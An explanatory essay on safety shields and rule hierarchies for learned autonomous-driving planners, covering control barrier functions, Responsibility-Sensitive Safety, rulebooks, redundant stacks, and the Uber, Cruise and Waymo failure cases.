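A shield that plans for the worst case can leave a car stuck at a busy junction, because another driver could always do something dangerous, however unlikely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) accepted a small risk instead. Their shield permitted an action if the car, driving as safely as possible afterwards, would have a probability above 0.9999 of completing its turn without a collision.

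The shield was tested on a simulated left turn at a junction without traffic lights. One comparison policy followed hand-written rules, and another learned from a reward with a collision penalty. Each table cell gives the collision rate over 10,000 runs and the average number of time steps to finish the turn.

| Other road users | Hand-written rules | Penalty only | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.05%, 41.8 | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.00%, 17.2 |
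| One car | 2.18%, 26.6 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.00%, 22.4 |
| Both | 3.62%, 42.1 | 0.96%, 22.2 | 0.00%, 28.5 |

The shielded policy took 52 percent longer than the penalty-trained one with another car present and 28 percent longer with both a car and a pedestrian, but it was faster with only a pedestrian. A policy that chose at random among the permitted actions also had no collisions, but it needed 87 steps when both were present. Training therefore made the shielded policy faster, but the shield alone was enough to prevent collisions. Raising the collision penalty could not replace the shield, because the unshielded policy learned to stay where it was when the penalty was 5.

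Ten thousand runs without a collision are too few to confirm the threshold. A policy that crashed once in 10,000 turns would pass the same test 37 percent of the time. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so a car that accepted a new risk of 0.0001 at each of 28 steps could reach a total risk of almost 0.3 percent.

The experiment also gave the shield exact positions and the other car's intended route. Even on a coarse grid, the two cars and the pedestrian had more than 23 million possible combinations of states, so Bouton and colleagues solved the problem separately for the other car and the pedestrian and permitted only actions that were acceptable in both solutions.

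### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the grid with a formula, which suits continuous controls such as steering and braking. The engineer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. The controls *u* must then satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times *h*. The closer the car gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly *h* is allowed to fall, and at the edge it cannot fall at all.

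Given the policy's proposal *u*<sub>0</sub>, the shield solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

to find the permitted action closest to it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied such constraints to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle *D* metres away at speed *v* and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is *v*²/8, so let *h* = *D* − *v*²/8. If the car accelerates at *a*, then *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/4. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the inequality becomes

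$$a\ \le\ 4\left(\frac{0.5\,h}{v}-1\right)$$

Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² while the car is travelling at 15 m/s. At 80 metres from the obstacle, the shield allows up to 2.9 m/s², so the proposal passes. At 60 metres, the shield reduces the acceleration to 0.25 m/s². At 40 metres, the car has to brake at 2.4 m/s², and at 28 metres it has to brake at its maximum of 4 m/s².

A larger constant in α would let the policy approach faster and brake later, so the choice of constant also trades progress against safety margin. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, criticise fixed boundaries of this kind because the same boundary can be too strict in one traffic scene and unsuitable in another. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes adjusting the shield's caution to the policy's confidence. In preliminary tests with small racing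 cars, the adjusted shield matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed shield in the conditions the system was designed for, and was as safe as the most cautious fixed shield outside them.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An engineer still has to decide what other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, address this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car on the road can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot prevent them from steering into it. RSS therefore requires that a car never cause a collision and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

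For a car following another, the reasonable worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub>. The rear car may still be accelerating at *a* during its response time ρ, after which it brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. If their speeds are *v<sub>f</sub>* and *v<sub>r</sub>*, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\frac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

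where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped obstacle. It accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². During the response time, it travels 7.5 metres from its initial speed plus 0.25 metres from the acceleration. It is then travelling at 16 m/s and needs 16²/8 = 32 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 39.75 metres.

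If the vehicle ahead is also doing 15 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 14.1 metres to stop, so the required gap shrinks to 25.7 metres. The guarantee fails if the front car hits something and stops faster than the assumed limit allows. If the formula instead allows unlimited braking ahead, the required gap returns to 39.75 metres, the same as for a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally at such distances, and they want regulators to set these values.

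When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". After its response time, the car must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it may not set off. A proof by induction shows that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. The car can work out the response for each road user separately and obey the strictest, which keeps the calculation manageable in traffic.

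RSS also covers reckless cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility and the duty to avoid an accident when doing so won't cause another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it more as a way of breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check than as a method of driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the distance rule prevents collisions, and a way to carry the proof over to executable code.

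### Recent results on driving

Tests from 2026 suggest that shields and similar layers can prevent many of a learned planner's crashes, though far from all. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) adds a guard to a planner that drives from camera images. In 3,625 five-second simulated scenes, the guard more than halved the number with an incident. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, reports a larger effect in four simple driving simulations, where a shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 percent. That figure needs confirmation, because the experiment used few training runs and its appendix lists identical error margins for collision rates and distances.

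*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) shows how a safety layer can reintroduce a progress objective. The layer revises the learned planner's path before the car follows it, and favours paths that make progress. On 220 simulated routes, it reduced collisions from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre while the car completed more of each route.

| Version of the layer | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
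|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the progress term | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without the feasibility test | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |

The feasibility test, which checks whether the car's outline would overlap an obstacle, prevented some collisions without reducing the number of completed routes. The progress term increased completed routes by seven and collisions by eight. These counts are small, but an auditor who examined only the policy's reward would have missed this tradeoff.

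### When the shield cannot protect the car

A shield's calculations depend on the output of the perception system. If perception misses an obstacle, the RSS formula has no distance to check, and the car may accelerate into the obstacle. The camera-based planner in *Guarded Latent TransFuser* misjudged where the road ended, and a shield using the same road map would have the same error.

A shield must also keep a larger safety margin when its information is late. In the 15 m/s example, another half second of delay raises the safe gap from 39.75 to 52.1 metres. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) found the same pattern in a driving simulator. As the delay in observing another car grew, the shield intervened earlier and for longer, because it had to allow for the most dangerous thing that car could have done since it was last observed.

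A shield should also be cautious when perception is uncertain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that receives a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. If the set includes both "arm out" and "arm folded", a cautious shield makes the car wait. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of classes the perception system distinguishes, reaching 1,023 with ten classes.

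Sometimes no safe action exists. Suppose the car travelling at 15 m/s first detects the obstacle 30 metres away. Even if it does not accelerate, it covers 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s², it then hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). Theorems about shields usually exclude such cases. Tomashevskiy assumes that an acceptable replacement action is always available, and the RSS proof assumes that the car starts with a safe gap, which another driver can remove by cutting in. When no safe action exists, what the car should do depends on its fallback and on which rule it relaxes.

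### A legal violation that hits nothing

A shield can work as designed and still approve an illegal manoeuvre. Suppose the car is waiting behind a school bus with its stop arm out, and the next lane is empty. The policy proposes to change lanes and pass. RSS checks the gap to the bus, the sideways distance and the traffic in the next lane, and finds all three safe. Its rule about poor visibility may slow the car in case a child steps out, but passing slowly is still illegal. If that rule doesn't slow the car, the log would record no intervention, so a low intervention rate is not evidence that the car obeys traffic law.

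The gap exists because these shields enforce only some driving rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, explicitly excludes general traffic law. The intersection shield of Bouton and colleagues covers only collisions, and the highway shield covers only distance. If the objective rewards progress, a policy with such a shield can still save time by breaking the rules that the shield omits.

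An engineer could add those rules. Alshiekh and colleagues list staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit as rules that a shield could enforce, and the bus formula has the same form. But each legal rule needs its own inputs. A collision shield only has to detect that something large is ahead, whereas a bus shield has to recognise a school bus and the state of its arm and lights.

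### Shielding in training or only at deployment

Developers can add a shield to a finished policy or include it in training. Adding it afterwards needs no retraining, but *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the shield may force safe but inefficient behaviour. A policy trained without a shield can also repeatedly move towards the limit and be forced back, causing jerky motion that engineers call chattering.

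Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the difference on a simulated drone. It had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the space in which it was allowed to fly. Some policies trained without a shield. Others trained with one and lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction:

$$r'=r-\beta\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{applied}}\rVert^2$$

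Here β sets the size of the correction penalty. The table shows the return, out of 250, with the shield on and off, and how abruptly the controls changed with the shield on.

| Training | Return, shield on | Return, shield off | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Shield, β = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Shield, β = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Shield, β = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

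Training with the shield gave higher returns and smoother flight when the shield was on. It also cut violations during training from 83 percent of steps to 0.2 percent, although each step took about five times as long to compute. But with a small correction penalty, the policy became almost useless without the shield. With a penalty of 10, the return no longer depended on the shield, but the drone still broke its limits whenever the shield was off.

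Alshiekh and colleagues explain how such reliance arises. Suppose the policy proposes to pass the bus, the shield makes the car wait, and training assigns the reward for waiting to the proposal to pass. Proposing to pass then scores the same as proposing to wait, so the policy never learns to prefer waiting, and the shield, which was meant as a backup, becomes the only safeguard. If perception later misses the stop arm, the shield fails to intervene, and the policy has not learned to wait on its own.

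*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a sufficiently permissive shield does not reduce final performance, as long as the same shield stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same shield on during and after training, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. Neither result shows that the shield can be safely removed after training.

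A developer can also fine-tune an existing policy behind a shield and penalise the policy whenever the shield intervenes. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) did this with policies that collided on unfamiliar maps. With a shield based on barrier functions, the share of actions that needed correction fell from 13.7 to 6.1 percent. When tested in simulation without the shield, the fine-tuned policy was safe and traffic throughput rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles a second, so the policy had not become safe merely by stopping.

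For a road vehicle, the best-supported choice is to train with the shield, penalise the policy when the shield corrects it, and keep the shield on after training. Developers should also test the policy in simulation with the shield off, because a policy that has learned nothing about the rule can still get good results with the shield on.

### Training toward the safe set

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses the shield only in training. The method alternates between one step that moves the policy towards the recorded expert's actions and several safety steps that move the policy's actions towards the nearest ones the shield would accept.

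The advantage over a penalty shows in a simple example. Suppose that the expert takes a bend at 13 m/s where the safe limit is 12. With a penalty of weight λ on the squared excess, training minimises

$$\frac12(v-13)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,\,v-12)^2$$

and settles at *v* = 12 + 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 the policy drives at 12.1 m/s, and no finite weight brings it down to 12. In the interleaved method, an imitation step might also raise the speed to 12.1 m/s, but eight safety steps that each halve the excess would bring it within 0.0004 m/s of the limit.

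Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car. They counted a violation when the car left the track's permitted width or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Driver | Shield while driving | Drives with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert controller | No | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert controller | Yes | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Imitation of the expert | No | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
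| Imitation of the shielded expert | No | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with the best penalty weight | No | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved training | No | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Copying a safe driver did not produce a safe policy, because small copying errors still took the car off the track. Interleaved training cut violations to about a sixth of the rate with the best penalty, and lap times were nearly the same.

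The theory behind the method does not explain this result, as Cao and Borrelli acknowledge. Only 6 to 7.5 percent of the states used in the safety steps needed a correction. Most of each update changed the policy's actions in states that needed none, violating the theorem's conditions. The benefit came through the training data. During training, the policy drives and the method records what the expert would do in the states it reaches. A safer policy reached more useful states. When the researchers trained a plain imitator from scratch on data collected in an interleaved run, it had violations in 3.6 percent of drives, compared with 30.6 percent on data from a plain run.

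Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers only the states in the training data. The seven violations in 720 drives amount to about one every 1.8 hours of simulated racing, far too many for a public road. Cao and Borrelli call a runtime filter "a sensible fallback". Their method is more promising for making interventions rare than for replacing the shield. It can also teach only the rules that the safe set contains, and on the racetrack that set covered the edges of the track.

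## Ranking the rules and planning the fallback

A shield needs at least one permitted action to choose from, and in traffic there isn't always one. Suppose a truck has broken down in the car's lane, and the car can't pass it without crossing the solid line that separates the lane from oncoming traffic. A human driver would usually wait for a gap and then cross the line, which many traffic codes allow. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) calls such a crossing the "lesser evil". To choose it for the right reason, a planner needs a ranking of its rules that determines which one to break.

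### Three paths past a broken-down truck

Suppose the planner is considering three paths. The car could wait behind the truck, which will stay for ten minutes. It could pass the truck at once, leaving 0.8 metres less than the safe gap to an oncoming van. Or it could let the van go by and pass the truck 12 seconds later.

| Path | Shortfall in safe gap | Time over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
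| Wait behind the truck | 0 m | 0 s | 600 s |
| Pass at once | 0.8 m | 5 s | 0 s |
| Pass after the van | 0 m | 5 s | 12 s |

Under a strict, or lexicographic, order, the planner compares the paths on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If the safe gap comes first, the solid line second and delay third, the first rule eliminates the option of passing now. The second eliminates passing after the van, so the car waits for ten minutes. It would wait even if the delay were ten hours, because the first two rules leave only one path.

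If the engineer ranks delay above the solid-line rule, the car passes the truck after the van has gone by, but it would also cross a solid line on an empty bend to save a tenth of a second. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) use a narrower rule that avoids this. The rule, called blockage, is violated only if a path ends stuck behind an obstacle. They rank blockage above lane keeping, and lane keeping above path length. With this order, the car may cross the line to get past the truck, but never just to save time.

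Blockage is still a progress objective, and here it outranks a traffic rule. A stopped school bus also blocks the lane, so the same ranking could send the car around it. To prevent this, the engineer has to rank the school bus rule above blockage, or define blockage to exclude vehicles the car must legally wait for.

### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed this approach at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that belonged to the car-parts supplier Aptiv. In their system, a rule is a function *r* that assigns a number to each possible outcome *x*, meaning the movements of everyone in the scene. The number is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the severity of the violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

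$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{some higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

In other words, *x* may be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. When every rule has its own rank, this is the strict order described above. But an engineer may leave two rules unranked relative to each other. For example, one path might squeeze past a parked car within the lane, while another crosses the lane boundary to leave more room. If neither lane keeping nor clearance has priority, the rulebook permits both paths, and the developer can choose. In tests by Censi and colleagues, nuTonomy's planner crossed the boundary when clearance ranked first and stayed in the lane when lane keeping did.

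Even when every outcome is bad, a planner that uses a rulebook picks the least bad one, so each rule has to measure how badly a path breaks it. Once a car is speeding, slowing down reduces the violation if the speed rule counts the seconds above the limit, but not if it only records whether the car exceeded the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the planner still favors braking when the car can no longer avoid hitting someone.

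The order also settles questions that many people would rather not leave to a planner. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions ranked equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked above the others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The impact was faster, but the other driver was at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that regulations should set the priorities concerning safety and liability after a public debate. They regard every priority below human safety as open to discussion.

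In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Extending a rulebook this far is risky because only a rule added at the very bottom is certain to preserve the existing order. In their robotaxi example, comfort and progress are at the bottom, so a school bus rule added there would rank below progress. An engineer who puts it higher has to recheck the decisions that lower rules used to settle.

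Priorities can also depend on the vehicle's job. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above road rules such as not driving against the flow of traffic. The benchmark's algorithm can also learn a ranking from people's judgements of sample drives, by swapping the priorities of rule groups whenever the swap makes the ranking fit those judgements better. Learning from judgements carries the same risk as learning a reward from human driving. If the people judging the drives dislike long waits, the algorithm could rank progress above traffic law.

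### Strict orders and weighted sums

A weighted sum puts all rules at equal rank, as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes. Suppose a planner adds 100 penalty points per metre of missing gap, 20 per second over the solid line and 1 per second of delay. Waiting behind the truck then adds 600 points, passing at once 180 and passing after the van 112, so the planner lets the van go by first. But if more traffic is coming and the next safe gap is 90 seconds away, waiting for that gap and then passing adds 190 points, so the car pulls out in front of the van. At these weights, 0.8 metres of missing gap count the same as 80 seconds of delay. Under a strict order with the safe gap first, the car would not pull out in front of the van, however long the wait.

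Large weights can imitate a strict order. If the planner distinguishes shortfalls of one centimetre and delays can reach 600 seconds, the weight on the gap must exceed 60,000 points per metre to outweigh any delay. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that takes this approach, from Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The planner's rules are sorted into four tiers (safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency), with penalty weights that span eight orders of magnitude. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

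The main reason to accept this weakness is speed. Each time it plans, a strict planner has to optimise the tiers one by one from the top, holding each result fixed before moving to the next. The Torc planner instead solves a single problem, in a median time of 28 milliseconds, and replans ten times a second.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. A squared penalty always leaves a small violation, as in the earlier example of the bend with a 12 m/s safe limit. A penalty proportional to the violation leaves none, provided that each unit of violation raises the penalty by more than it improves the rest of the objective. Hajieghrary and colleagues knew this but chose the squared form because it made their solver more reliable. Their planner relaxed its collision constraint in 2.5 percent of time steps and its road-edge constraint in 4.9 percent. Most of these were presumably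 small intrusions into a safety margin rather than crashes.

They tested the planner on 150 recorded Waymo scenes, using simulated traffic that reacted to the car. Averaged over 16 safety and traffic rules, its compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers'. It did worse than the drivers on some rules, including speed limits (by 2.3 points) and staying on the drivable surface (by 2.1 points). Twelve of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including those for stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no term of their own in the planner, so it gave them no priority, whatever their place in the rulebook.

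The planner also records how far it relaxed each constraint in every planning cycle. After an incident, an engineer can use this record to see which constraints it relaxed, which they couldn't tell from a single total cost.

In a strict order, even a tiny difference on the top rule overrides everything below it. If the top rule measures the probability of a collision, a path that lowers it by one in a billion ranks above a path that saves any amount of time, and staying parked ranks above both. To be usable, the top rule has to treat a range of paths as fully compliant, such as all those that keep a safe gap. The definition of that gap then determines how much risk the car may take to make progress.

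### Tesla's rolling stops

Developers can deliberately add exceptions even to a highly ranked rule. In October 2020, Tesla began giving some customers a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software that could roll through stop signs. According to the recall report Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in early 2022, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if the owner had enabled the function and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility also had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

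These conditions rank avoiding a collision first, progress second and the stop sign third. Tesla reported no known crashes or injuries from the feature. But a full stop gives a driver time to notice someone they have missed, and a car that rolls through whenever it detects nobody loses that protection when its detection fails. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla disabled the feature through a software update.

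These rolling stops could look identical on the road to those a planner learns by imitating people. Tesla could fix them by switching off a feature with written conditions, but a developer with an imitation-trained planner would have to retrain it or add a check.

### Learning the aims and computing the path

Another way to protect a rule is to enforce it outside the part of the planner that learns. In their 2016 paper on rare accidents, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed splitting the planner in two. A learned policy chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle specifying whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep its distance. An ordinary optimisation program then turns the Desires into a cost function and finds the path that minimises it while satisfying fixed hard constraints, such as staying on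 the road and keeping away from other vehicles.

For example, suppose that the policy has labelled a vehicle "give way" and that the two paths cross. If the car reaches the crossing point at time step *i* and the other vehicle at step *j*, with τ seconds per step, the cost is

$$\bigl[\tau(j-i)+0.5\bigr]_+$$

where the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The cost is zero if the car arrives at least half a second after the other vehicle. If it arrives only 0.3 seconds later, the cost is 0.2. This timing is a preference, so the program may trade it against speed or position. The ban on coming too close to the other vehicle is a hard constraint, so a policy that wrongly chooses "go ahead" can make the car pushy but cannot make the program accept a path that breaks the ban.

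Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a double merge, where vehicles enter from both sides and many need to cross to the other side within a short distance. They first trained the policy to imitate human drivers, then improved it through self-play. They describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data.

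The split protects only the rules on the fixed side. The paper's example constraints cover the road edge and other vehicles, so they would let the car pass a stopped school bus, as a collision shield would. The constraints also have to cover enough time ahead. The planner in the demonstration planned one second at a time. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 15 metres in that second but needs 28 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so a path can be clear for the whole second and still make a crash unavoidable. The safe distances in RSS address this problem.

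*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar split but also learns one of the constraints. The system learns from drone recordings of traffic how typical each small movement is of human driving. An optimiser then plans a path within fixed limits on speed, acceleration and distance to the vehicle in front, and excludes movements that are too unusual by the learned measure. In tests, the planner never violated the learned constraint, which is unsurprising because the optimiser enforced the same measure that the researchers used to count violations. The learned constraint also cannot distinguish a lawful habit from a common illegal one, so a rule against rolling stops would still need to be a fixed constraint.

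### Layered driving stacks in 2025 and 2026

Companies now commonly put a second system around or beside a learned planner, but their public documents vary widely in how much detail they give about these layers. Waymo calls the layer that checks its learned planner's paths "separate and rigorous", but the separation may not be complete. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its foundation model produces both trajectories and signals for validating them, and that the model's descriptions of objects and road features make validation in the car possible. If the check relies on the planner's own description of the scene, both could miss the same stop arm. Waymo's descriptions of the layer do not specify which traffic laws it includes, how it ranks them, how much of the layer engineers wrote by hand or what the car does when the layer rejects a path.

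NVIDIA, whose DRIVE AV software runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, keeps its two systems further apart. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes an end-to-end AI system alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's product page describes the classical stack as safety-certified. For robotaxis, NVIDIA offers a layer of "deterministic, rule-based functions" as guardrails for AI models. The functions it names include automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring. These help prevent collisions and lane drift, but none would make a car wait for a school bus.

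NVIDIA's documents also leave out how the car chooses between the two stacks. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) cites Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, as saying that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. This could mean a strict ranking with safety first, or a weighted sum in which more comfort can make up for somewhat less safety. In the CLA, a human driver also has to supervise the system.

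Mobileye gives the fullest description of its decision procedure in an account of a 2024 company event. With three independent systems, a car can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, by majority vote. But there is no majority if one system proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight. Mobileye therefore gives the systems different roles. The primary proposes a path or an estimate of where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether the proposal is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the proposal of the third system, the fallback.

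Suppose that each system fails independently with probability ε. The result is wrong if the guardian accepts a bad primary, or if the car switches to a bad fallback. Adding up these cases gives

$$\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)=3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$$

which is the same as for a majority vote. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. A presentation by Mobileye states the general result, that the error shrinks with the square of ε, and makes its assumption of independence explicit.

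Redundancy also reduces the testing a developer needs. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind BMW's traffic-jam system and gives a simplified example with three sensors. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. Showing the same result by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

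The formula's estimate holds only if the three systems fail independently. If they share a mistake once in 10,000 cases, that is about 33 times as often as the three-in-a-million failure the formula gives. A rule missing from all three systems is an especially serious shared mistake. If none of them contains the school bus rule, the primary proposes to pass the bus and the guardian approves, regardless of the calculated reliability.

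Mobileye has also returned to separating aims from safety. In its newer design, Mobileye says, a slower AI model reasons about the whole scene but makes only decisions that "don't affect safety", while a fast system contains the safety layer. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the slower model does not steer or brake but changes the planner's priorities, for example so that it avoids overtaking. It therefore matters a great deal which decisions are classed as affecting safety. Recognising that a bus is loading children requires understanding the scene, but the resulting duty to stop has to bind the planner like any other safety constraint.

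### How the minimal risk condition can fail

When neither the planner nor its backup can continue, the car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which Waymo's safety report (2020) calls a "safe stop". This requirement doesn't specify when to start stopping, where to stop or whether the car should move again, and serious failures have involved each of these decisions.

#### Uber's delayed braking

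On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 final report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

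Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second at this point because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that second, the car still did not brake fully, because the design reserved full braking for collisions it could prevent. For any other collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator, the last fallback, had been looking at a phone. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

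Poor perception and prediction caused most of the delay, but the last second was lost because Uber had deliberately traded safety for smoother driving. On a dry road, a car braking at 7 m/s² slows by about 25 km/h in one second. Reserving full braking for preventable collisions treats all unavoidable collisions as equally bad. Censi and colleagues avoid this mistake by measuring impact energy. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and changed the software to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact.

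#### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h), according to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned. In a recall report filed with NHTSA the following month, which covered 950 cars, Cruise explained that the software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

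Pulling over is often the right choice, but clearing the lane is partly a progress objective, and Cruise had built it into the fallback. That objective should have ranked below a rule against moving while someone might be under the car. The rule must also treat a pedestrian the car has lost track of as possibly still there. After an impact, the car should not move until it has positive evidence that its surroundings are clear.

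#### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stood still at junctions. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, writes that the cars were unable to drive without working signals. Waymo gave a different account three days after the blackout. It said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes requested confirmation from a human that it was safe to go. The blackout produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

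Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 90. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue waits five minutes for an answer. Requesting help is a cautious choice for one uncertain car, but it fails when hundreds become uncertain for the same reason. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

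### Stopping too readily or too late

Uber's car waited too long for certainty that the danger was real, and Waymo's cars waited too long for certainty that the way was safe. Suppose that a hazard is real with probability *p*, that failing to stop for a real one causes harm *H*, and that stopping for a false one causes harm *C*. Stopping is the better choice when

$$pH>(1-p)\,C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

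If a missed hazard is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds one in 1,000. But the harm from a needless stop varies. A sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, and a stopped car at a junction does more harm when ten others are already blocking it. A threshold that suits one car on an ordinary day can therefore be too low for a whole fleet during a blackout.

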